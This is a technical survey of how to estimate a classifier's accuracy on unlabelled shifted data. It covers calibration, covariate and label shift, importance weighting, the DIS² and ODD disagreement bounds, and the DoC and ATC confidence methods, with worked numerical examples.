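# Predicting a Classifier's Accuracy on New Data Without Labels, and Testing Those Predictions on Realistic Shifts

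## The task of estimating accuracy without labels

Accuracy prediction means estimating how often a trained classifier is right on inputs whose correct labels are unknown. Researchers also call it accuracy estimation, performance prediction or AutoEval. People need these estimates when they use a classifier on data unlike its training data.

For example, a classifier might sort images into ten classes and get 95% of its validation images right (labelled images that its developers held back from training). The developers then receive 8,000 unlabelled images from a new supplier and want to know what share of them the classifier will classify correctly. If the new images resemble the validation images in every respect, 95% is a fair guess. If they are darker, come from another country, or are drawings instead of photographs, the true figure could be 90% or 40%.

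Drops of that size do occur. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (Deng and Zheng, 2020) tests a classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, on two other digit collections. The classifier got 64.08% right on USPS, a collection of digits from American mail, and 25.46% on SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs. Random guessing among ten digits would get 10%.

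One way to estimate accuracy on new images is to label a random sample of them. Four hundred labels would usually fix the accuracy to within about five percentage points, and for a single target set this may be cheap enough. Deng and Zheng argue that hand-labelling is often expensive and covers only a few conditions. Labels for the cars in one set of traffic images, for example, are little help in estimating the same licence-plate reader's accuracy in other weather or light. If the incoming data keep changing, each change means paying for new labels. The case for estimating accuracy without labels is therefore strongest when there are many target sets or when one set keeps drifting.

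### Statement of the problem

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, start from a fixed classifier *f*, labelled source data that the classifier did not see in training, and an unlabelled target set. Write *X* for an input and *Y* for its correct label. The source data are pairs (*x*, *y*) from a distribution P_S(*X*, *Y*). The target set consists of inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ alone, from a different distribution P_T. The quantity wanted is the share of correct predictions on the target set:

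accuracy = (1/*n*) × (number of *i* for which *f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ)

where the labels *y*ᵢ exist but nobody has them. An accuracy predictor is any procedure that takes the classifier and the unlabelled inputs, usually with the source data as well, and returns an estimate between 0 and 1. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, a benchmark for such predictors, also admit a weaker output: a score on any scale whatever, so long as it goes up when accuracy goes up.

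Accuracy prediction shares many methods with two related tasks, out-of-distribution detection and domain adaptation. Out-of-distribution detection looks for individual inputs that belong to none of the classes the classifier knows. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes these from shifted inputs that still have a correct label. A blurred photograph of a dog should still be labelled "dog", but a house number has no correct label for a classifier of animals and vehicles. Accuracy prediction normally assumes that every target input belongs to a known class, and it estimates a single number for the whole set. Domain adaptation changes the classifier so that it works better on the target data, whereas accuracy prediction estimates how well the existing classifier performs.

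Deng and Zheng introduced AutoEval as a distinct problem in July 2020, and in 2022 Garg and colleagues cited at least four more papers proposing methods for it, all from 2021. Some of those methods gave reliable estimates only if the classifier's probabilities stayed trustworthy on the target set. Others needed labelled data from several more domains (groups of data that share a source, style or condition) to learn how some measurable property of a dataset relates to accuracy. Garg and colleagues used labels only from the source, and Yu and colleagues kept this restriction when they defined the problem for their benchmark three years later.

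### Softmax, confidence and calibration

Most predictors begin with the classifier's own probabilities. A neural classifier computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits *z* into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of class *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier predicts the first class, and its confidence, the highest of the probabilities, is 0.844.

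Nothing in that formula makes 0.844 the chance of being right. Whether it is depends on calibration, the match between confidence and the share of predictions that are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this at every level of confidence *p*:

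P(prediction is correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*

Averaging both sides over all predictions shows that accuracy equals mean confidence. If the classifier in the opening example were perfectly calibrated on the supplier's photographs and its mean confidence there were 0.88, its expected accuracy would be 88%, and nobody would need labels to estimate it.

The usual measure of how far a classifier falls short of this ideal is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

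ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / *n*) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

The error of mean confidence as an estimate of accuracy is at most the ECE, and it is smaller when overconfidence at some confidence levels cancels underconfidence at others.

Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of their day were badly calibrated. In a 110-layer network, mean confidence was well above accuracy, which is called overconfidence. They recommended temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number *T* before the softmax. With *T* = 2, the logits above become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and confidence falls from 0.844 to 0.629. The order of the classes stays the same, so temperature scaling changes confidence but not accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out. Developers choose the *T* that best fits the labels of held-out source data.

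Calibrating a classifier on source labels does not guarantee that it is calibrated on the target set, because calibration depends on the distribution of inputs and labels as well as on the classifier. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that validation and test data come from the same distribution, which is false by definition for a target set. Of 100 target predictions with confidence 0.8, only 55 may be correct, and the softmax outputs would look the same as if 80 were.

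Ovadia and colleagues measured this failure by training a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and testing it on images altered with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths each. Without correction, the median ECE over the distorted sets was 0.127, and it was at least 0.288 on the worst quarter of them. Temperature scaling lowered those figures to 0.049 and 0.180. An error of 18 points or more on the harder sets is still too large to tell 90% accuracy from 75%.

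In newer networks, temperature scaling can worsen calibration under shift. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that recent image networks tend to be underconfident on source data. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate on the large ImageNet collection but had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. Shift raises confidence relative to accuracy in both old and new networks. In an underconfident network, this partly offsets the underconfidence, so calibration can improve as the images get worse. A temperature fitted on source data removes the underconfidence beforehand, which is probably why scaling can then make calibration worse. For a recent network named EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five corruption strengths and by 0.034 at the fifth. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also found no benefit on satellite images with artificial cloud.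 Among models pretrained on satellite imagery, the mean ECE was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it.

Calibration does not always collapse under shift, and the choice of classifier matters. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, which come from collecting different data rather than altering existing images. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. For single models, adding a few unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, to the data used to repair calibration also helped. But better calibration on the target set often came with worse calibration on the source, and without target labels a developer cannot directly check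 whether calibration on a given dataset has improved or worsened.

### What can change between source and target

How wrong an estimate can be depends on what has changed. The joint distribution of images and labels can be factored as P(*X*) P(*Y* | *X*) or as P(*Y*) P(*X* | *Y*), and in the standard kinds of shift, one factor changes while the other stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(*X*), changes, while the probability of each label given the image, P(*Y* | *X*), stays fixed. Suppose the source photographs of animals were taken mostly in daytime, with some at dusk, and the target photographs were taken mostly at dusk. Dusk photographs become more common, but the probability that a given image shows a fox stays the same. In the strict version that Garg and colleagues use, every kind of target image must also have had some chance of appearing in the source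 data. A new mix of daytime and dusk photographs meets that condition, but drawings do not if the source data held only photographs.

In label shift, by contrast, the class frequencies P(*Y*) change but the distribution of images within each class stays the same. For example, a chest X-ray classifier may move from a screening programme, where few patients are ill, to a specialist ward, where most are. Diseased lungs look the same in both settings but are more common on the ward.

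In subpopulation shift, the mix of groups in the data changes. This often exposes a spurious correlation, a pattern that helped predict labels in the source data but does not hold in the new data. Yu and colleagues use CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with hair colour as the label. In the training data most blond people are women and most men have black hair, while the test set consists mostly of blond men. Standard classifiers tend to label these men "not blond" with high confidence. The correct label for each portrait has not changed, so this can also count as covariate shift, but it is distinctive because the classifier's confidence does not reveal these errors.

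The labelling rule, P(*Y* | *X*), may also change. Two clinics can grade the same photograph of a retina differently because they follow different guidelines for diabetic eye disease. A classifier trained on one clinic's grades then loses accuracy at the other, even though the pixels, the softmax outputs and everything else a predictor can measure are identical. More unlabelled photographs do not help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) states, for its own setting, that more unlabelled inputs give a more exact estimate of the input distribution but no information about which labelling rule produced the data. Garg and colleagues' proof that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift is based on this limitation.

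Real target sets rarely fit any one of these descriptions. When Roschewitz and colleagues tested chest X-ray classifiers across two large collections, the scanners, patients and disease prevalence all changed together. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most work on performance estimation has made strong assumptions about the source of the change, most commonly that P(*Y* | *X*) stays fixed. A developer cannot verify that assumption from unlabelled data alone.

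### One model on many datasets, or many models on one

Papers in this field often use the same words for two different tasks. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives them separate names. Dataset-centric evaluation estimates one classifier's accuracy on each of many target sets. Model-centric evaluation ranks many classifiers by their accuracy on one target set. The developers with the 8,000 photographs face the dataset-centric task and need an actual percentage, while a team choosing among thirty downloaded networks for a new job needs only the ranking.

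The two needs call for different measures of success. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points. Spearman's rank correlation ρ compares orderings only. It ranks the items by score and again by true accuracy, takes the difference *d*ᵢ between the two ranks of each item, and computes, when there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

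A value of 1 means identical order, −1 means reversed order, and values near 0 mean that the score says little about the order. Four invented target sets show how far the measures can part:

| Target set | True accuracy | Predicted accuracy | Error in points | Rank, true and predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 20 | 1 and 1 |
| B | 80% | 65% | 15 | 2 and 2 |
| C | 70% | 60% | 10 | 3 and 3 |
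| D | 60% | 55% | 5 | 4 and 4 |

Every rank difference is zero, so ρ = 1, a perfect rank correlation. But every prediction is wrong, and the MAE is 12.5 points. Guessing 75% for every set would give a lower MAE of 10 points but would not rank the sets.

Doubling each prediction in the table and subtracting 50 gives the true accuracy, but finding that rule requires knowing the true accuracy of at least two of the sets. Published MAE figures that rest on a fitted line also require known accuracies. *CIFAR-10-Warehouse* (Sun, Leng and colleagues, 2023) scores each method on 180 target sets by fitting a line to 179 of them, using their labels, and predicting the accuracy of the one left out. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it uses labels that the developers in the opening example do not have.

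Some papers report a third measure, the coefficient of determination R², which shows how closely the points follow a straight line. Yu and colleagues prefer ρ because a few outliers can inflate R² and R² ignores which way the line slopes. In one of their tests on paintings, a score had an R² of 0.881 and a ρ of −0.911, so it was strongly related to accuracy but ranked the models in nearly the reverse order.

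A method that predicts one network's accuracy well across datasets may still rank different networks poorly on a single dataset. Deng and colleagues tested plain mean confidence on both tasks. For three CIFAR-10 networks, each evaluated on many corrupted versions of the test images, it tracked accuracy well, with an average R² of 0.891. When they used it to rank 65 different networks on a single set with heavy noise, ρ was 0.049, so the ranking was almost uninformative, although on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, ρ was 0.833. The results for the two tasks use different measures and different networks, so they are not strictly comparable, but there is a plausible reason for the gap. A single network tends to be overconfident to a similar degree across datasets, and a fitted line can correct for much of that. The degree varies across the 65 networks, so a network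 can rank first because it is more overconfident than the rest.

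## What can be proved, and under which assumptions

Garg and colleagues prove exactly when unlabelled target data are enough to determine accuracy. Their Proposition 1 assumes that a developer knows the source distribution P_S(*X*, *Y*) and the distribution of target inputs P_T(*X*) exactly, which would require infinitely large datasets. Even then, the developer can work out the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if these two distributions, together with any assumptions about the shift, uniquely determine the target's label probabilities, P_T(*Y* | *X*).

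If only one set of label probabilities is possible, averaging over it gives the classifier's error. Conversely, suppose that two sets of label probabilities fit everything known but differ on some images that occur in the target. With two classes, 0 and 1, let a classifier predict 0 wherever the first set gives class 1 a higher probability than the second set does, and 1 wherever it gives class 1 a lower probability. On all these images, the classifier is wrong more often under the first set than under the second, so its error depends on which set is true. The source data and the unlabelled target data are identical in both cases, so no procedure can return the correct error for both.

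This proof uses a classifier chosen to suit the ambiguity, so it does not show that every classifier's accuracy is unknowable. If a classifier predicts "cat" for an image and the only open question is whether the image shows a dog or a fox, the prediction is wrong either way. But a developer without target labels cannot check that the ambiguity is harmless.

It follows that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Suppose, for example, that a crude camera produces only two images, A and B, each of which may show a cat or a dog. The classifier predicts "cat" for A and "dog" for B. In the source data, 60% of images are A, and the classifier is right 80% of the time. In the target set, 80% of images are A. The table gives the source proportions and two versions of the target, one for each of the standard assumptions.

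| Image and correct label | Source | Target under covariate shift | Target under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cat (classifier right) | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| A, dog (classifier wrong) | 15% | 20% | 5% |
| B, cat (classifier wrong) | 5% | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| B, dog (classifier right) | 35% | 17.5% | 11.7% |
| All A images | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 77.5% | 86.7% |

Under covariate shift, an A image still shows a cat 75% of the time and a B image still shows a dog 87.5% of the time. Since 80% of the target images are A, accuracy is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.875 = 77.5%. Under label shift, 90% of cat images and 30% of dog images are still A, and only the share of cats *q* has changed. The share of A images in the target is therefore 0.9*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.8, so *q* = 0.833 and accuracy is 0.833 × 0.9 + 0.167 × 0.7 = 86.7%.

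Both versions contain exactly 80% A and 20% B, so more unlabelled images would not help to choose between them. Accuracy has fallen by 2.5 points under one assumption and risen by 6.7 points under the other. Without any assumption, any accuracy from 0% to 100% is possible, because every A could be a dog and every B a cat.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption. Under label shift, the share of A images must lie between 30%, if all the animals are dogs, and 90%, if all are cats, so a target set with 95% A images would rule out pure label shift. A share of 80% is possible under label shift, so choosing between label shift and covariate shift then requires knowledge of how the data arose. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) links label shift to problems in which the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms and objects cause images, and covariate shift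 to problems in which the input causes the label. By that reasoning, label shift is the more natural assumption if the same camera has moved to a street with more cats. It is a poor assumption if the camera has changed, because cats then no longer produce the same images.

Garg and colleagues illustrate their corollary with two overlapping bell curves, one per class, in place of A and B. They claim that in this setting covariate shift and label shift give different errors for every classifier. That claim is too strong, because the last step of their algebra has a sign error. If the target has more cats than the source, a classifier that always predicts "dog" has the higher error under label shift, and one that always predicts "cat" has the higher error under covariate shift. The errors change continuously as the decision threshold moves between these extremes, so some threshold gives the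 same error under both shifts. The corollary still holds, since it needs only one classifier for which the errors differ.

### Importance weighting

Once a developer has chosen an assumption, importance weighting turns it into an estimate. The method averages over the labelled source images, but counts each one more or less heavily so that the source imitates the target. In general, the correct weight is the ratio of the two joint distributions:

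target accuracy = E_S[ *w* × 1{*f*(*x*) = *y*} ], with *w* = P_T(*x*, *y*) / P_S(*x*, *y*)

Here E_S is the average over source data, and 1{…} equals 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. Without target labels nobody can compute this ratio, but each assumption makes one factor cancel:

- Under covariate shift, P(*Y* | *X*) cancels and *w* = P_T(*x*) / P_S(*x*).
- Under label shift, P(*X* | *Y*) cancels and *w* = P_T(*y*) / P_S(*y*).

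In the two-image example, the covariate-shift weights are 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 for A and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for B. Applying them to the correctly classified source images gives a predicted accuracy of 1.33 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.775. The label-shift weights are 0.833/0.5 = 1.67 for cats and 0.167/0.5 = 0.33 for dogs, which give a predicted accuracy of 0.867.

The label-shift weights depend on the target's class frequencies, which are not observed. The equation for *q* above recovered them from the share of A images, and practical methods estimate them similarly from a classifier's predictions. This works only if the classes look different enough. For one such method, Garg and colleagues cite the condition that no class's input distribution is a combination of the other classes' distributions. If cats and dogs both produced image A 60% of the time, the share of A images would be 60% for any mix of animals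 and would contain no information about *q*.

Covariate-shift weights raise a different difficulty when the source lacks some kind of target image, because the weight for that kind has zero in its denominator. Suppose the target is 60% A, 20% B and 20% C, where C is a drawing and the source has no drawings. A and B contribute 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.875 = 62.5 points of accuracy. The source data contain no evidence about accuracy on C, so the target accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5% to 82.5%. A weighted average that leaves out C does not show this uncertainty.

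Even if the source contains every kind of target image, it may contain too few of some kinds. *Mandoline* (2021) includes a test in which an irrelevant feature appears in every target example but only a small fraction of source examples. Suppose a developer labels 10,000 source photographs, and 1% of them carry a watermark that appears on every target photograph. The 100 watermarked source photographs get a weight of 100 each, and the other 9,900 get zero. The estimate then uses only 100 images, so its margin of error can be up to about ten points.

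A standard diagnostic for this problem is the effective sample size:

*n*_eff = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²

The effective sample size is 100 in the watermark example and 86% of the source sample in the two-image example. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) derives how it shrinks as the average squared weight grows. The weighted estimate is correct on average when the assumption holds and the weights are exact, but *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) notes that its variance can become infinite when weights are large enough. In a worked case in *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017), the variance of the weights grows exponentially as the source covers a narrower part of the target population.

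Images make both difficulties worse, because a photograph has thousands of pixel values and nobody can estimate its probability density reliably. A common workaround is to train a domain classifier, which predicts whether an image came from the source or the target, and convert its probabilities into weights. If the source holds photographs and the target holds cartoons, a good domain classifier separates them almost perfectly. Nearly every source image then gets a weight close to zero, and the few with larger weights dominate the estimate.

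Several remedies limit the damage by giving something up. One is to clip the weights at a maximum. Another, which *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses, is the relative density ratio:

*w*_α = P_T / (α P_T + (1 − α) P_S)

This ratio cannot exceed 1/α, so α = 0.1 caps it at 10. But the weighted source no longer matches the target exactly, so the estimate is biased even if covariate shift holds. A third remedy is to compute weights from fewer features, which *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) found can enlarge the effective sample. *Mandoline* does this by having users write functions that tag the properties they think matter. In the test above, its weights left out the irrelevant feature, and the relative error was only 0.01. However, users have to know which properties matter.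 If watermarked photographs were also harder to classify, leaving out the watermark would make the estimate too high.

Assumptions other than covariate shift and label shift can also identify accuracy. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) assumes that the labels and a few features may change together, while the distribution of the remaining features given those stays fixed, and proves when the data determine the accuracy. This assumption suits a table with named columns, such as age and income, better than an image, where a change of style alters nearly every pixel.

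### When the population and the data pipeline change together

Sometimes the missing knowledge is available outside the dataset. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, by Leest and colleagues, distinguishes two sources of change in the business records a model runs on. The population may change, for example because customers of a music service listen less. Or the pipeline that prepares the records may fail, for example because a faulty join between two tables replaces real listening counts with zeros. Both lower the recorded activity, but only the customers who have lost interest are more likely to cancel than before.

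Leest and colleagues compared importance weighting with optimal transport for estimating a cancellation model's F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of cancellations it catches. Optimal transport pairs each new record with a similar labelled one and copies the label across, so it assumes that the recorded features have changed while the outcomes have not. The table gives each estimate's mean absolute error over 30 draws, on the F1 scale from 0 to 1.

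| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only on the change it assumes. After the failed join, importance weighting gave more weight to source customers with zero activity. Those customers really were inactive and likely to cancel, unlike many of the customers with zeros in the new data. When both changes happened together, making no correction worked better than either method.

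Leest and colleagues propose reproducing each change separately on labelled source data. If a log records that the join failed for half the new records, they blank the same columns in half the source records. They then reweight the source using only columns that the fault did not touch, and score the model on the result using the known labels. On twelve tabular prediction tasks with injected missing values, the average error in estimated accuracy was 1.70 points, compared with 2.54 for reweighting alone, 2.69 for reproducing the fault alone and 3.38 for assuming no change. The combined method was usually the best across their datasets and measures. One exception was F1 on loan defaults with missing values, where assuming no change had a lower error (2.90 points against 3.39).

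The same procedure can undo one fault at a time to estimate how much each repair would help. In a simulated twelve-week run of the cancellation model, the failed profile join affected many records in week 6, but fixing it would have helped little. Fixing a changed payment-code mapping would have helped more.

These results do not contradict the impossibility proof, because the pipeline logs supply information that unlabelled inputs lack. The conditions were also favourable, since Leest and colleagues injected the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, gave the method full knowledge of them. The method still assumes that the distribution of the other features and the outcomes, given the untouched columns, does not change. In week 8 of the simulated run, the method missed a sharp fall in performance as the observed cancellation rate nearly doubled. Performance also fell without the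 injected faults. All the data were tables, but image collections have a similar ambiguity, since darker pictures may mean more photographs taken at night or a changed exposure setting.

### Bounding the error with a critic

Another option is to find an upper limit on the error instead of an exact figure. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) does this with a method called DIS². The method searches for a plausible labelling rule under which the classifier would do badly on the target, and uses the error under that rule as the limit.

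Write ε_S(*f*, *h*) for the share of source images on which two classifiers *f* and *h* predict different classes, and ε_T(*f*, *h*) for the share of target images. The disagreement discrepancy is the difference:

Δ(*f*, *h*) = ε_T(*f*, *h*) − ε_S(*f*, *h*)

If *y*\* is the true labelling rule, disagreeing with *y*\* is the same as making an error. The target error of *f* is therefore exactly its source error plus Δ(*f*, *y*\*). Nobody knows Δ(*f*, *y*\*), so DIS² replaces *y*\* with a second classifier, the critic, trained to make the discrepancy as large as possible. The procedure has four steps:

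1. Set aside some source and target images for the final measurement.
2. Train a linear critic on the network's internal features, or on its logits. On source images, an ordinary logistic loss rewards the critic for predicting the same class as *f*. On target images, a disagreement loss rewards it for predicting a different class.
3. Repeat with several starting points and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out images.
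4. Add the measured source error, the critic's discrepancy and an allowance for sampling error.

The disagreement loss on a target image is log(1 + exp(*z*ₖ − *z̄*)) / log 2, where *k* is the class that *f* predicts, *z*ₖ is the critic's logit for that class and *z̄* is the average of its other logits. The loss falls as *z*ₖ decreases relative to *z̄*. The choice of loss matters because a critic that finds too little disagreement produces a limit that is too low. Critics trained with this loss reached an average held-out discrepancy of 0.332, against 0.169 with an earlier loss based on negative cross-entropy.

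With *n*_S source images and *n*_T target images, the final bound is

target error ≤ source error + Δ(*f*, critic) + √[ (*n*_S + 4*n*_T) log(1/δ) / (2 *n*_S *n*_T) ]

where the first two terms on the right are measured values and δ is the accepted chance that an unlucky sample makes the bound fail. With 5,000 images of each kind and δ = 0.01, the square root adds 4.8 points. With 500 of each it adds 15.2.

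In the two-image example, the critic with the largest discrepancy disagrees with the classifier on A and agrees with it on B. It disagrees on 80% of target images and 60% of source images, a discrepancy of 20 points. Adding the source error of 20% gives an upper limit of 40% on the target error, or a lower limit of 60% on accuracy, before the sampling allowance. The lower limit holds under both covariate shift and label shift, but it is well below the actual accuracies of 77.5% and 86.7%, respectively.

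The bound's one assumption is that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labelling rule. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is reasonable because training selects the critic to make *f* appear inaccurate, whereas the true labels were not chosen for that purpose. The assumption can still fail. If every A image in the target were a dog, the classifier's accuracy would be at most 20% and the limit of 60% would be wrong.

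*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) sets out the classical result that test error is at most training error plus a discrepancy plus a term λ, the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the chosen family achieves on the source and the target. λ is large when the source and target images are labelled by incompatible rules, as with the two clinics that grade retinas differently, and in general nobody can estimate it without target labels. Stavropoulos proposes a training objective that removes the source-error term from the guarantee, but λ remains. DIS² has no λ in its formula because it assumes one labelling rule for source and target and requires the critic to be at least as pessimistic as that rule, but the uncertainty behind λ remains.

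Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on eleven collections of image datasets, with shifts that included corruptions, new subpopulations, other hospitals and drawings instead of photographs. They compared it with methods that estimate accuracy directly, including mean confidence and average thresholded confidence, which counts the target images on which the classifier's confidence is above a threshold. The table shows how often the true error was no higher than the predicted error, and the average gap between the two. It excludes classifiers trained to make source and target features indistinguishable.

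| Method | True error within prediction | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| DIS², critic on features | 100% | 28.1 |
| DIS², critic on logits | 98.9% | 14.9 |
| DIS² on logits, no sampling allowance | 75.6% | 8.9 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 28.9% | 6.7 |
| Mean confidence | 10.0% | 10.9 |

Using logits roughly halves the gap because a critic with fewer inputs can disagree with the classifier in fewer ways. The average gap is still 15 points, so a classifier with a true accuracy of 80% would typically get a guarantee of about 65%. That is useful for deciding whether deployment is safe but too loose for tracking small changes.

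The comparison with direct estimates is somewhat unfair, since they are meant to be close to the true accuracy, not cautious. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore also lowered the competing estimates by a fixed amount, learned from all the dataset collections except the one under test. With this adjustment, average thresholded confidence did not exceed the true accuracy in 94.4% of cases, and its average gap was 15.0 points, close to DIS². But when the adjusted estimates did exceed the true accuracy, they did so by 8.8 points on average, against 0.1 points for DIS². The adjustment also requires labelled target sets, which DIS² does not.

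The table leaves out classifiers trained with domain-adversarial training, which pushes a network to produce features that are indistinguishable between source and target data. A critic using such features cannot easily agree with the classifier on the source and disagree with it on the target, so its discrepancy stays small whatever the true error is. For these classifiers, the logit bound held only 75% of the time. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this weakness from their assumption, and a developer can avoid it by checking how the network was trained.

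Researchers who have target labels can test the assumption afterwards. If the true error is well below the bound on enough labelled images, this proves that the critic was pessimistic enough. Among shifts with at least 500 target images, Rosenfeld and Garg proved this for 55.7% of cases with critics on features and 25.7% with critics on logits. The remaining cases are undecided. This check supports the method's record on past datasets, but it cannot certify a new target set without labels.

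The search for the critic can also fail. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that training with earlier losses is not guaranteed to find the critic with the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data. The limit can then be too low although a sufficiently pessimistic critic exists.

### Making the critic less pessimistic

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, identify one reason why DIS² bounds are so loose. The training objective rewards the critic for agreeing with the classifier on source images and disagreeing with it on target images. These goals conflict when source and target overlap, as they often do, because some kinds of image are then common in both. In 4,000 artificial two-dimensional datasets, DIS² critics disagreed with the classifier more on source data as the overlap grew, and their bounds became looser than necessary.

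ODD, short for overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy, reduces the reward for disagreement where the source and target domains overlap. It trains a domain classifier and multiplies the disagreement loss on each target image by the estimated probability that the image comes from the target. An image unlike anything in the source keeps nearly its full weight, while one that could equally well come from either domain gets half. The agreement loss on source images is unchanged, so the critic tends to agree with the classifier being evaluated wherever the domains overlap.

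The change requires the further assumption that, within the overlap, the classifier's errors make up no larger a share of the target than of the source. The two-image example shows how this can fail. With equal numbers of source and target images, a good domain classifier gives an A image a 57% chance of coming from the target. The reward for disagreeing on A then falls from 0.80 to 0.46, which is less than the 0.60 reward for agreeing on the source copies. The critic therefore agrees with the classifier everywhere, the discrepancy is zero, and the lower bound on accuracy is 80% before the sampling allowance. This bound holds under label shift, where accuracy is 86.7%. It fails under covariate shift, where accuracy is 77.5%, because A images are both harder and more common in the target.

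The gain on real data was moderate. Mishra and Liu reran the DIS² experiments on most of the same image collections and added a collection of online comments. For critics on logits, excluding domain-adversarial classifiers, the average gap fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points. Most of the improvement came where target accuracy was high, and the overlap was probably large there too.

In exchange, the share of valid bounds fell from 98.9% to 93.4%. With δ = 0.01, a bound whose assumptions hold should fail at most 1% of the time, so a failure rate of 6.6% suggests that the assumptions were false for some shifts. Mishra and Liu suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap, since its probabilities depend on how long it trains and which features it receives. When the bounds failed, they overestimated accuracy by only 2.9 points on average.

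## Estimates from the classifier's confidence

A developer who wants a best guess of the classifier's accuracy, rather than a cautious bound, can compute one from its output probabilities without training a critic or modelling how the inputs have changed. Researchers commonly use average confidence, difference of confidences (DoC) and average thresholded confidence (ATC). Each method takes some relation between confidence and correctness in the source data and applies it to the target set.

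### Average confidence, DoC and ATC on ten images

Suppose a developer has ten labelled validation images and ten unlabelled target images, and the classifier outputs these confidences:

| Images | Confidences | Mean | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | .99 .98 .97 .95 .93 .90 .85 .80 .60 .55 | 0.852 | 80% |
| Target | .97 .92 .88 .81 .75 .66 .62 .58 .51 .45 | 0.715 | unknown |

Average confidence simply takes the mean. If *c*(*x*) is the classifier's confidence on input *x*,

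estimated accuracy = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ *c*(*x*ᵢ)

which gives 71.5% for the target. The estimate relies on calibration, which the validation images give reason to doubt, since mean confidence there was 5.2 points higher than accuracy.

DoC, which Guillory and colleagues proposed in 2021, corrects for that overconfidence. Its simple version assumes that accuracy falls by as many points as mean confidence:

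estimated accuracy = source accuracy + mean target confidence − mean source confidence

In the example this is 0.800 + 0.715 − 0.852 = 0.663. Garg and colleagues print the formula with source error in place of source accuracy, apparently by mistake.

ATC, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, counts images instead of averaging confidences. It takes three steps:

1. Run the classifier on labelled source images that it did not see in training, and record its confidences and its error rate.
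2. Choose a threshold *t* so that the share of these images with confidence below *t* equals the error rate.
3. Run the classifier on the target set. The share of images with confidence of at least *t* is the estimated accuracy.

In symbols, with P_S and P_T for shares of the source and target images,

P_S( *c*(*x*) < *t* ) = P_S( *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* )

estimated accuracy = P_T( *c*(*x*) ≥ *t* )

The classifier got two of the ten validation images wrong, so two validation confidences must lie below the threshold. A threshold of 0.70 achieves this. Five of the ten target confidences are above 0.70, so the estimated target accuracy is 50%.

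The three estimates differ mainly because of the middling confidences. Average confidence gives an estimate of 7.15 correct predictions, including 2.82 from the five target images below 0.70. ATC counts those five as wrong and the other five as right, for a total of 5. DoC subtracts 0.052 from every image's confidence, for a total of 6.63. Mean confidence is 13.7 points lower than on the validation images, and DoC predicts an equal fall in accuracy. ATC predicts a fall of 30 points because three more images are below the threshold. The target confidences alone do not show which estimate is most accurate.

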